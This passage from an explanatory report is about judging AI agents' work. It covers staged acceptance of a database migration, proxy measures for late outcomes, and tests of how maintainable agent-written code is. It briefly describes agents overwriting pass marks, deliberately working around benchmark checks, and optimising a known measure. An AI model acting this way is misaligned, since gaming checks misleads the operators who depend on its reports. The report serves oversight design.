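| Expected late sign | Refund totals differ from the payment provider's statement | Compares the two at quarter-end |

The source and its age matter because an assumption is often only as reliable as the page it came from, as in Amazon's wiki incident. Writing down an assumption can also help reveal something the agent didn't know, as the first row shows. The agent had never heard of the finance program, so it could not have listed it as a risk. But it could list the programs it believed were affected, and a year of logs would show that a fifteenth program had read the same records at the end of every quarter.

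The agent should write its entries while it works. In the runs that Shen and colleagues studied, the number of earlier steps grew from about 5 to about 30, while the share relevant to the current step fell from 33% to 14%. A decision from the first few minutes is easy to overlook in such a long history. If the agent writes the record only at the end, it may describe the final result clearly but leave out the assumptions it made at the start.

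The shop also has to protect the record. A conference write-up by AI Engineer (2026) describes a pattern in which a first agent turns a vague request into lasting files, including a list of features. An agent that can edit such a list can mark an item as passed or overwrite it. The shop should let the agent add entries but not alter old ones, and keep the pass marks in a file only the checker can write to.

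An agent can still leave out a mistake it never noticed, so the shop should worry more about an empty list of untested conditions than a long one. The checker can reject a submission whose list omits an obvious condition such as quarter-end.

### The shop's criterion in full

The task is meant to let the shop sell and ship goods, issue refunds and close its accounts using the new tables. The criterion could read as follows.

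Hand-over, day 0:

1. Every order, payment and refund in the old layout has a match in the new one, and the totals agree for each month and currency.
2. A trial order and a trial refund succeed.
3. Every program that read the order records in the past 13 months has run correctly on a test copy, with the clock set to its next due date.
4. The agent has submitted its record and a list of everything it deleted or changed outside the new tables.

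Provisional acceptance, day 0 or 1:

5. Somebody other than the agent has repeated the checks and run several that the agent has never seen. The head of engineering decides on the result.
6. The old order table remains in place, read-only. The agent has no permission to delete it or any backup.
7. The agent can no longer change live records or alarms. Any repair is a new submission and must satisfy items 1 to 5.

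Observation window:

8. The window lasts at least 30 days. It stays open until the shop has checked the first quarter-end refund report, the first day with twice the usual orders, and one failover, which the shop will carry out by day 14.
9. The head of engineering reopens the task if a program fails because of the new layout, if refund totals differ from the payment provider's statement without explanation, or if a recorded assumption proves false in a way that affects the result.
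10. After a repair, the shop repeats only the events that the repair could affect.

Final acceptance, about day 100:

11. Within 20 days of the quarter-end, the finance manager compares the refund report with the payment provider's statement and signs if they agree.
12. The agent's remaining access ends, and the shop may delete the old table.
13. If an event is still missing on day 180, the head of engineering arranges a rehearsal, extends the window once to a named date, or accepts the work and writes down the untested risk.

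Item 3 would probably have exposed the broken refund report on day 0. The window is there in case it misses the problem, perhaps because the program runs from a copy of the records on a computer in the finance department and leaves no trace in the logs. The report then fails on day 80, as before, but the migration is still an open task with an owner. The agent's record lists a missing column as an expected sign, and the old table still holds the earlier refunds for comparison. A developer can change the report to read the new tables and run it again for the same quarter. The finance manager might still sign on day 100. If the shop had closed the task on day 0, it might already have deleted the old table, and the finance department would have had to work out that a migration eleven weeks earlier had caused the failure.

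### The cost of keeping work open

Critics can object that staged acceptance leaves work open forever, because there is always another quarter-end. An operator who can reopen a task may also use that power to demand extras. Even with a limited window, if the shop makes ten changes a day and each stays open for 100 days, it would have 1,000 open tasks at any moment, and people soon stop reading a list that long.

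An expiry date stops a task from staying open indefinitely, and a written list of reasons for reopening makes it harder to add new demands. But expiry adds no evidence that the task succeeded. A task that closes on day 60 only because its window ended is as likely to have a quarter-end fault as it was on day 59. If the shop treats every expired window as a pass, it repeats its original mistake at a later date. Under the criterion, a named person therefore records any expected event that never happened.

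The shop can keep the number of open tasks manageable in two ways. First, most changes don't need a long window, so the shop can give something like a spelling correction on the returns page final acceptance at hand-over. Second, many of the remaining tasks can share an event. One correct set of quarter-end reports can settle that item for every change made during the quarter, so the work of checking grows with the number of events rather than the number of changes. But if a report fails, any of several hundred changes could be the cause, and the shop depends on the agents' records to narrow the search.

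The objection is strongest for outcomes that are years away or may never happen. The quality of the shipping module becomes clear when somebody adds foreign deliveries, and the shop may never sell abroad. Keeping that task open would mean assigning it an owner, and perhaps holding back part of a contractor's payment, while waiting for an event with no date. The shop does better to set a limit of a few months, accept the module with "never extended to a second currency" listed among its untested conditions, and treat any later rewrite as new work.

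## Choosing early measures that predict the late outcome

Some outcomes take longer to appear than the shop is willing to wait. Suppose it asks an agent to rewrite the emails that new customers receive after their first order, because it wants more of those customers to still be ordering a year later. The agent finishes in an hour. The shop could have exposed the refund report's fault early by changing the clock on a test copy, but doing that here wouldn't show how customers will behave next year. The shop needs something it can measure within a month, such as how many customers place another order.

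A proxy milestone is an early, checkable result that an operator uses in place of the late outcome. An operator can pick one by intuition, but for a surrogate, past cases must show that it predicts how a change will affect the late outcome.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Patients who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress the irregular beats seemed likely to save lives. Such drugs won approval because they lowered the rate of irregular beats, according to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026). A randomised trial then compared two of them with a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), NEJM Journal Watch reports. Hsiao and Parast say the mistake led to thousands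 of deaths.

The correlation was real, but it came from comparing patients who also differed in other ways. A badly damaged heart can cause both irregular beats and death, and a drug that stops the irregular beats doesn't repair the damage. The drug may also cause harm itself.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter condition. Let W record whether a case received the change, S the early measure and Y the late outcome. In simplified form, the condition is

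P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Prentice required that, once the shop knows a customer's early result S, knowing which emails the customer received doesn't improve its prediction of the late outcome Y. Among customers who placed exactly one more order in the first month, those who got the new emails must be just as likely to be ordering a year later as those who got the old ones, and the same must hold for every other number of orders. Prentice also required S to help predict Y, since otherwise a change in S would imply nothing about Y.

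Prentice's example from breast cancer screening shows how demanding this is. Researchers hoped to judge screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that women without that diagnosis had almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. It also had to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women had the same risk after the diagnosis. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

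A surrogate is also specific to a particular kind of change. Prentice notes that blood pressure may be a fair measure for comparing two blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, whether a customer orders again within a month might be a good measure for comparing emails but a poor one for comparing delivery charges.

### Learning the prediction from past cases

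One early measure rarely captures everything a change does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method has three steps:

1. From past cases with known early and late results, estimate h(s) = E[Y | S = s], the average late outcome among cases whose early result was s.
2. Run a trial in which chance decides who gets the change, and record S for everyone.
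3. Subtract the mean of h(S) in the group without the change from the mean of h(S) in the group with it.

S can be one measure or several, and the past cases determine how much weight each one gets. The shop might start with the number of further orders in the first month.

| Further orders in first month | Past customers still ordering after a year, h(s) | Share of customers, old emails | Share of customers, new emails |
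|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| One | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| Two or more | 80% | 10% | 14% |

The mean of h(S) is 35.0% with the old emails (0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 80) and 39.2% with the new ones. After one month, the shop can therefore estimate that the new emails will keep another 4.2% of all customers ordering after a year.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the estimate also depends on three assumptions. First, the emails must affect Y only through S. If they also irritate people who then unsubscribe in month six, the first month's orders won't show it. Second, no unmeasured factor may affect both S and Y. If richer customers order more at first and also stay longer, part of the gap between 20% and 80% reflects their income, which the emails don't change. Third, past customers must resemble the new ones. A table built from people who joined during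 a sale may give wrong predictions for people who paid full price.

Some failures of these assumptions can't be detected from the data. Hung and Chen (2026) point out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that an effect that bypasses the early measures is impossible to identify, because no case has both a recorded change and a recorded late outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, using nine years of records. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. The programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers then set aside the late results from Riverside and learned h from data on 13,725 people in three other places. The index, built from employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters, predicted a gain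 of 6.1 points.

The effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, which overstated the long-term effect because the programme's early lead faded. The index corrected for this using the other places' records, which showed how much early employment tends to last. It also needed enough early data. With only the first quarter, it predicted a gain of just 1.1 points.

The close match depended heavily on assumptions that don't always hold. A direct check showed that people in Riverside had slightly lower employment than people elsewhere with the same early record, so the places were not fully comparable. When the researchers dropped the assumption that the whole effect passes through the early measures, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. One success in job training is also little reason to trust an index in a different setting,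 such as a shop's emails. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

### When the average rises and the outcome falls

A change can improve an early measure that is strongly correlated with the late outcome and still make that outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, which VanderWeele (2013) discusses in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*.

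Suppose an agent redesigns the shop's home page, and the shop uses first-month visits to predict whether customers will still be ordering after a year. Half of its customers are loyal and half are wavering, but the shop doesn't know which are which.

| | Visits, old page | Visits, new page | Still ordering, old page | Still ordering, new page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal half | 10 | 13 | 80% | 80% |
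| Wavering half | 4 | 3 | 50% | 44% |
| All customers | 7 | 8 | 65% | 62% |

In the shop's past records, 50% of customers with 4 visits stayed, as did 80% of those with 10, so each extra visit appears to add 5 percentage points to retention. The new page raises average visits from 7 to 8, and the shop expects retention to rise from 65% to 70%, but it falls to 62%. The extra visits come from loyal customers who would have stayed anyway, while wavering customers visit less often and more of them leave.

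In this example, the page affects retention only through visits, so the assumption that the whole effect passes through S holds. The prediction still fails because loyalty is a hidden cause of both visits and retention. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem at streaming services, where people with more free time watch more and keep their subscriptions longer.

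The shop could have noticed the danger in the first month. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher early scores must go with better late outcomes, the change must not reduce the share of cases above any given score, and among cases with the same early score, those with the change must do at least as well. The second condition can be checked without late outcomes, and the new home page fails it. Every customer made more than three visits with the old page, but only half do with the new one. An operator should therefore look beyond the average of an early measure to its whole spread and to groups such as recent and long-standing customers. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for auditing proxy metrics, searches for groups of users in which a proxy fails.

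With several completed studies, an operator can also estimate the chance of the paradox in the next one. Hsiao and Parast measure how much the relationship between S and Y varied across past studies, simulate many relationships that vary by a similar amount, and count how often the late effect is negative. The operator needs to know whether the surrogate will work for the next change. Hsiao and Parast argue that it matters little whether the surrogate's conditions held in the study that validated it, because that study's late outcome is already known.

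### What online platforms have found

Online platforms routinely use early measures to predict late outcomes, because most of their experiments last a few weeks at most. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought effects seldom change direction between the short and the long run.

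In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation software, covering 1,098 variants. They compared the conclusion a surrogate index would have given after 14 days with the effect measured over 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the variants had no statistically clear effect at two months, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The 63-day average also included the 14 days already used in the index. The launch decisions are more informative. The index identified 65% of the variants that qualified for launch at two months. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also qualified at two months and none proved clearly harmful.

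Netflix can make up for missed improvements by running more tests. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 53% more two-week tests would produce the same total gain as two-month tests. An operator with only one set of emails to judge can't do this. The shop's problems can also take longer than two months to appear, as when the refund report broke on day 80.

Early results have sometimes reversed in the long run. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. Most of the effect came from switching off the controls against clickbait and ad farms. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.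 The workshop's participants thought reversals were more common for changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments. An email with a misleading subject line is much like clickbait, so the shop should be wary of judging such an email by its open rate.

Even when an effect doesn't reverse, its size can change enough to alter a decision. At Pinterest, a notification badge first raised daily use by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because platforms tend to reserve long experiments for their most important changes.

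The participants also found simple measures hard to beat. Often the best predictor is the short-run version of the target itself, which for the shop would be first-month orders. This works less well for rare purchases such as travel and for radically new products. A simple measure also makes it easier to see why a score moved, while people soon lose trust in a complicated index that nobody can explain. The paper concludes that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment for learning or checking a surrogate.

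### What a single operator can borrow

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. These platforms can use their past experiments to choose measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared launch rules on 123 past tests before adopting a new proxy metric. But learning an index from experiments alone takes at least one long experiment for each measure in the index, and many organisations have too few.

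Even if the shop has never run a long experiment, it can learn h for the emails from its thousands of past customers, because each has both an early and a late result. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, took a similar approach to choosing which Boston Globe digital subscribers should get a discount. They predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits. The resulting rule performed about as well as one learned from the actual long-term revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison had low statistical power. The newspaper's subscribers are fairly similar to the shop's customers, but six months is much longer than the shop wants to wait.

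Data on past customers can show who stays without showing why. Bibaut and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden causes, such as free time, by using past experiments. Customers received each change at random, so the researchers can check whether the changes that raised the early measure also raised the late outcome. This method requires many experiments, which the shop doesn't have, so it has to rely more on its knowledge of its customers.

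Much of an agent's other work produces only one late outcome per task. In the shop's earlier record, for example, four of ten database changes had failed. Suppose reviewers had asked for extra tests on three of the four failures and two of the six changes that still work. Even if such requests had nothing to do with failure, at least three of the five would fall on failed changes 26% of the time, so this pattern is only weak evidence that they are a warning sign. If the shop searched through 20 unrelated measures, it would almost certainly find one that seemed to predict failure as well as this one.

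A plausible early measure can also mislead in software. The early gain in projects that adopted the Cursor editor soon faded, so an operator who judged the tool by its first month's output would have overestimated its value. The shop has so few comparable cases that it is probably better off trying a change the shipping module is likely to need later, or running a small experiment on the battery coating, than fitting a score to past tasks.

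### When the agent aims at the measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. For the surrogate index, the shop learned h from customers when nobody was trying to raise S. Once an agent tries to raise S, the new cases may no longer resemble the old ones.

This can happen without any cheating. Suppose the agent writes 100 versions of the emails and submits the one with the best early score. Assume that the versions' true effects on retention and the errors in their scores are both normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The winning version will score about 3.5 points on average, but its true effect will average only about 1.8. The agent has still found a good version, but its score is about twice its true effect because versions with lucky errors are more likely to win. Retesting the winner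 on new customers removes the errors that came from chance in the first sample, but not those that come from the measure itself, such as overrating a subject line that wins quick orders from people who never return.

An agent can also raise the score in a way not seen in past cases. Suppose the new emails contain a discount that expires on day 30, and 10% of customers use it to place a second order they would otherwise have placed in week six. They move from the "none" row of the shop's table to the "one" row, and the index rises by 0.1 × (50 − 20), or 3 points. The shop has given away the discount, but nobody has become more likely to stay. A workshop participant described a similar risk on platforms. Engagement at 7 days may have predicted engagement at 60 days in past experiments, but a team can break that link by sending every user a notification on day 7.

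Agents make both problems worse because they can easily produce variants and may have the operator's exact scoring criteria. In the benchmark of long software projects, about one submission in ten contained a deliberate workaround for the checks. Those checks tested code, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would exploit a sales measure, but operators can't assume they won't.

Using several measures makes it less likely that an agent will accidentally score well while missing the late outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of judging an advert by clicks. If past adverts were informative, clicks predicted purchases, but a clickbait advert can attract clicks without making anyone interested in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the website reduces the error. The shop could likewise count full-price orders, returned goods and unsubscribes alongside second orders.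 But an agent that knows all the measures can optimise for all of them, and each extra measure increases the number of past cases the shop needs.

The shop can also hide a measure, for example by telling the agent about second orders but privately checking full-price orders in the second month. The agent must then have no access to the sales reports that include that figure. Hiding a measure becomes less effective with use, because every rejection gives the agent some information about it, and a capable agent may guess an obvious measure from the start. Hiding the measure also won't help if customers leave in month nine for a reason that doesn't affect their behaviour in the first two months.

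Only late outcomes can show whether the prediction was right. The shop could choose 1,000 of its next 10,000 new customers at random and keep sending them the old emails for a year. With about a third of customers staying, this would measure the effect on retention to within about 3 percentage points. It would probably confirm a gain of 4.2 points, but it could not distinguish a gain of 1 point from no gain. If the new emails are better, the shop also loses sales by withholding them from these customers. The result takes a year, and by then the shop may have changed the emails several more times. If everyone outside the comparison group gets each new version, the comparison will measure the combined effect of all the changes, not the effect of the first one.

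### Choosing and retiring a proxy milestone

The shop should first check whether a test can trigger the failure early, as with the migration, because such a test is better than any proxy score. If no such test exists, the shop can choose a proxy as follows.

1. Write down the late outcome, the date on which somebody will measure it, and the decision that can't wait until then. For the emails, these are the share of customers still ordering after a year, a date 12 months away, and whether to send the new version to everyone.
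2. List the ways in which the change could help or harm that outcome, and find an early measure for each. Begin with the short-run version of the outcome and add another measure only if it covers something the first one misses, such as unsubscribes.
3. Test the candidates on past cases that played no part in choosing them. Compare their predictions with a simple rule, such as always predicting no effect, and use past randomised trials where they exist.
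4. Ask the three questions that VanderWeele proposed, as *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises them. Could the change harm the late outcome by a route that bypasses the measure? Could a hidden cause explain why the measure and the outcome go together? Could the change raise the measure for people whose outcome doesn't depend on it? Unless the answer to all three is "probably not", use the measure only to spot trouble and not to accept work.
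5. Before the agent starts, fix the score that the work must reach and the groups in which it must not fall. Require the agent to report how many versions it tried, retest the winner on new customers, and keep at least one measure hidden.
6. Let a good score justify provisional acceptance only. Keep a random group without the change until the date in step 1, and name the person who will compare the prediction with the result.

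If the shop can't keep the task open for a year, it can close the task and list the late outcome as untested, as it did with the shipping module. It should still make the later comparison to learn whether it can trust the same measure for the next set of emails.

The shop should also decide in advance when to retire the measure. One clear reason is a late result in the opposite direction that is larger than chance would explain. Another is a run of changes that each raised the early score while yearly retention stayed flat. If the shop moves to a different kind of change, such as from emails to prices, or discovers that an agent has seen the hidden check, it should stop relying on the measure at least until it has retested it. If 18 months pass without a comparison against the late outcome, the shop should stop using the measure in acceptance decisions.

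After the shop retires a measure, it should list the changes it accepted because of that measure and check the most important ones first, using whatever late results have arrived. Those results can also help it estimate a new h. Until a replacement measure has passed the same tests, the shop can limit new versions of the emails to a small share of customers and wait longer before sending them to the rest.

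## Testing long-lived code by making later changes now

The shop accepted its shipping module with "never extended to a second currency" among the untested conditions, because nobody knew whether the shop would ever sell abroad. It could have tested that extension on day 0 by asking a developer or agent who had never seen the code to add foreign deliveries, then throwing the result away. If the change had turned into a rewrite, the shop would have learned this while it could still refuse the module.

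The requested change is the follow-on task, and whoever makes it is the successor. The shop records whether the new feature works, how much time and rewriting it took, and whether anything that used to work has broken. A working feature alone may not show that the original code was easy to change, because a successor can get foreign deliveries working by copying the whole module and editing the copy, which leaves two modules to maintain. Measuring how long merged lines survive can't replace this test, since a line that nobody has edited may still be hard to edit.

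The result also depends on the successor's skill and the difficulty of the change. A tester can isolate the effect of the code by having the same successor make the same change to two versions of it.

### The same change on two versions

CodeThread, the framework behind *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, makes this comparison using existing benchmarks. Each benchmark task contains a real project, a written request for a change, the developers' own solution and a set of tests. The researchers turn it into two steps:

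1. They delete the bodies of the functions that the change concerns, leaving only the names and inputs. A language model describes what is missing, and an agent writes new bodies. The project's original functions serve as the human version.
2. The same model then carries out the original request twice, once on the human version and once on the agent's. The benchmark's tests decide whether each attempt succeeded.

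Between the steps, the researchers discarded any agent version that broke existing behaviour or already satisfied the later request. They drew 1,377 tasks from 78 projects in ten programming languages, covering bug fixes, new features and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The remaining tasks differed between models, so the main comparison uses the 406 that all four had in common. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model built on agent code instead of human code.

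| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (bug fixes in Python) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (bug fixes) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (larger, mixed changes) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent code lowered the success rate in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was GLM 4.7's on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. The FeatBench row deserves little weight because it covers only 16 shared tasks, on which Claude gained one success and GPT-5 lost two. Across the models, the average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring and 4.1 for bug fixes.

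In 454 cases a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64% of these, it succeeded on the human version. Each model had only one attempt per version, so luck probably explains some of the differences in both directions. On average, agent code made success less likely, but this is weak evidence about any single module.

The experiment may also understate the problem, because human developers had already chosen the functions, their inputs and their place in the project, and the agent only filled in the functions. The shipping module's weakness came from a structural decision to write every function for one currency, and an agent in CodeThread has few chances to make such decisions.

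### What standard complexity scores miss

The researchers then looked for features that predicted which version would win. They measured the number of paths through each function, the nesting, the number of statements, and Halstead volume, a count of operators and operands. Differences in these scores between the two submitted versions predicted almost nothing, with odds ratios from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no association.

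Changes to input checks and error handling were a better predictor. Where the agent's version differed from the human one in either, the odds that only the human version would win were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). A longer follow-on edit on the agent's version was similarly associated with that outcome, but an operator can't measure its length until someone has made the edit.

In one C project, the human-written function returned zero when an operation failed, while the agent's function printed certain errors and continued. In a Go project, the agent's function returned early and never stored the latest heartbeat, the signal that a program is still running. Both of the agent's functions passed the existing tests but caused a later test to fail.

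The shipping module could contain the same kind of fault. Suppose it returns a charge of zero for a country it doesn't recognise, instead of reporting an error. This would barely change a complexity score, and domestic orders would never reach that line. Once the shop delivers abroad, though, parcels to any country missing from the list would ship for free.

Still, these differences explain only part of the gap. A language model examined 262 cases in which the follow-on task failed only on the agent's version and that version differed from the human one in behavior or in how it worked. It traced the failed test to the difference in 20.6% of cases and classified the two as unrelated in 74.4%.

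Pan and colleagues found that agent code is no handicap once it passes every earlier test. They base this on a success rate 2.7 points higher than on developers' code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This conflicts with CodeThread's result, because its agent versions had also passed the tests of existing behaviour. The studies used different models and tests, and either difference could explain the conflict.

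### Months of changes in sequence

One later change can't show how problems build up. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of real history from 68 Python projects, averaging 233 days and 71 commits. An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code. The two agents repeat this up to 20 times, always working on their own earlier code.

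The benchmark scores progress after every round. Let n(c) be the number of tests that code c passes, c₀ the starting version and c\* the developers' later version. Progress is

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c\*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀), and

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) otherwise.

A value of 1 means the agents have caught up with the developers, and −1 means they have broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average over N rounds,

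EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, for i = 1 to N,

where a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose the starting version passes 100 tests and the developers' version passes 150.

| | Tests passed in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Progress | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast start | 130, 140, 120 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Slow start | 110, 130, 150 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

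With γ = 2, the rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8, so the slow starter's score is (0.4 + 2.4 + 8) / 14, or 0.77. A plain average would give both the same score.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight providers, covering the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen, MiniMax and Doubao families. Claude Opus models did best, and newer models always beat older ones from the same provider. But most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided this in more than half.

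The agents' code also looked better than it was. On solved tasks, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the developers on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length. But all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, which reflects complexity. A reviewer who judges by neatness could easily approve the wrong version. The index is weaker evidence than the broken tests, though, because CodeThread found that complexity scores hardly predict whether a later change will succeed.

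EvoScore can't isolate the quality of the code, because a strong model may score well by repairing its own poor work. This makes it more useful for choosing an agent than for judging a module. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating code quality from the ability to repair it, by running the same models on the same work in two ways. It divides the history of seven projects into 98 milestones. Agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but at most 38.0% when they had to build on their own. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, ahead of models including GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, while damage to older features accumulated. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

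In SlopCodeBench (Orlanski and colleagues), agents start with no code, so they make every structural decision themselves. The benchmark has 36 hand-written problems with 196 steps in total, and each step begins in a fresh session with only the existing code and a new specification. One problem asks for a program that searches Python code and later requires it to support other languages. If an agent wrote every function to handle only Python, it faces the same kind of rewrite as in the example of the shop with a single currency.

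A step counts as solved only if all its tests and all earlier tests pass. In the original study, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 14.8%, and no model solved a whole problem. Newer models have made limited progress on this measure. In November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 16.3%, Opus 5.5 at 14.3% and Fable 5.1 at 13.3%. GPT-6 Astra solved only three more steps than GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Opus models have improved more, from 8.2% for Opus 4.7 to 14.3% for Opus 5.5. The strict rule is much of the reason scores are low, because one early mistake can fail every later step. Opus 5.5 passed the tests of core functions in 74% of steps.

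When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to avoid bloated code, the first versions were cleaner, but the code then deteriorated at about the same rate as without the instruction. The share of solved steps also fell by 2.4 percentage points on average.

### When people make the later change

The best experiment with human successors, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), found no detectable difference between extending code written with an AI assistant and extending code written without one. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 other participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without using AI.

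The median time was 136 minutes for code written with an assistant and 173 minutes for the rest. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code, so the trial doesn't establish an advantage. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in code quality either. They wanted 128 participants in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The trial is therefore good evidence against a severe slowdown, but it could have missed a moderate one. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

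| | CodeThread | Chen and colleagues | Borg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the first code | Agents, in functions people had laid out | People, then agents | People, some with late-2024 assistants |
| Who extended it | Agents | Agents | People without AI |
| Size of the later work | One change, about three files | Up to 20 rounds | One change, typically four files |
| What counted | Tests passed or failed | Tests passed over time | Time and quality of working solutions |

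In the trial, most people who used AI worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and the researchers did not see anyone hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The shop's agent wrote its module alone, so its situation is closer to CodeThread than to the trial.

Who makes the later changes may matter as much as the tools. A developer who sees a charge of zero for an unknown country might stop and ask about it, while an agent might build on it. Neither study tested this. The long benchmarks also require dozens of changes, so small faults can combine, whereas each participant in the trial made only one change.

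The studies also measure different outcomes. Borg and colleagues timed only the people whose solutions passed the acceptance tests, a third of those assigned to the second phase. CodeThread records whether a change works, not how long it took. Agent-written code could cause more changes to fail without slowing the people who succeed.

### A follow-on test for the shipping module

The shop can require follow-on tasks before it provisionally accepts a module. Whoever does those tasks should resemble the module's future maintainer, which for most shops now means an agent with a developer checking its work.

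1. Before the agent starts, a developer who will maintain the module and the warehouse manager write six plausible changes. They use the list of requested features and past changes to similar code. Examples are delivery abroad in a second currency, a carrier that charges by volume, and one order sent from two warehouses. They keep two of the six in reserve.
2. The developer writes tests for each change that check only visible results, such as the charge at checkout. Tests that named particular functions would dictate the module's structure.
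3. At hand-over, the shop runs every existing test and tries some bad inputs, such as an unknown country, a missing postcode and a negative weight. The module must report an error, not return a charge.
4. A fresh agent, with no access to the first agent's conversation, makes each of the four changes three times. It starts from the submitted code every time.
5. The shop repeats step 4 on a second version of the module, which another agent has written from the same specification.
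6. An agent makes the four changes once more in sequence, each on top of the last. A developer makes one of them by hand.

The first agent must not see the follow-on tasks. If it knew about the second currency, it could prepare for that change alone, and by Goodhart's law success would no longer be good evidence of how well the module handles other changes. But if the shop already plans to sell abroad, it should put that in the specification. A rejection reveals something about the four tasks, so the shop uses the two reserve tasks when it tests the revised module.

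A reasonable threshold is 10 successes in the 12 runs of step 4. The module would pass about 89% of the time if a successor had a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, and about 2% of the time if that chance were 50%. These figures assume the runs are independent, but three attempts at one change tend to succeed or fail together, so the threshold protects less well than the figures suggest. The shop should also refuse the module if the same existing test breaks in two of the three runs of any change. The rule requires two breaks because a single one may be the successor's own mistake.

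Making the same change to the second version shows whether the change itself is too hard. If the successor fails on both versions, the shop should check the task and its tests before blaming the module. If a change needs twice as much rewriting on the submitted version as on the second, a developer should look for the reason.

Twelve runs can reveal a module where most changes fail, but they are too few to detect an average drop in success rate like those in CodeThread. Reliably detecting even the largest of those drops, from 45% to 32%, would take about 200 runs on each version.

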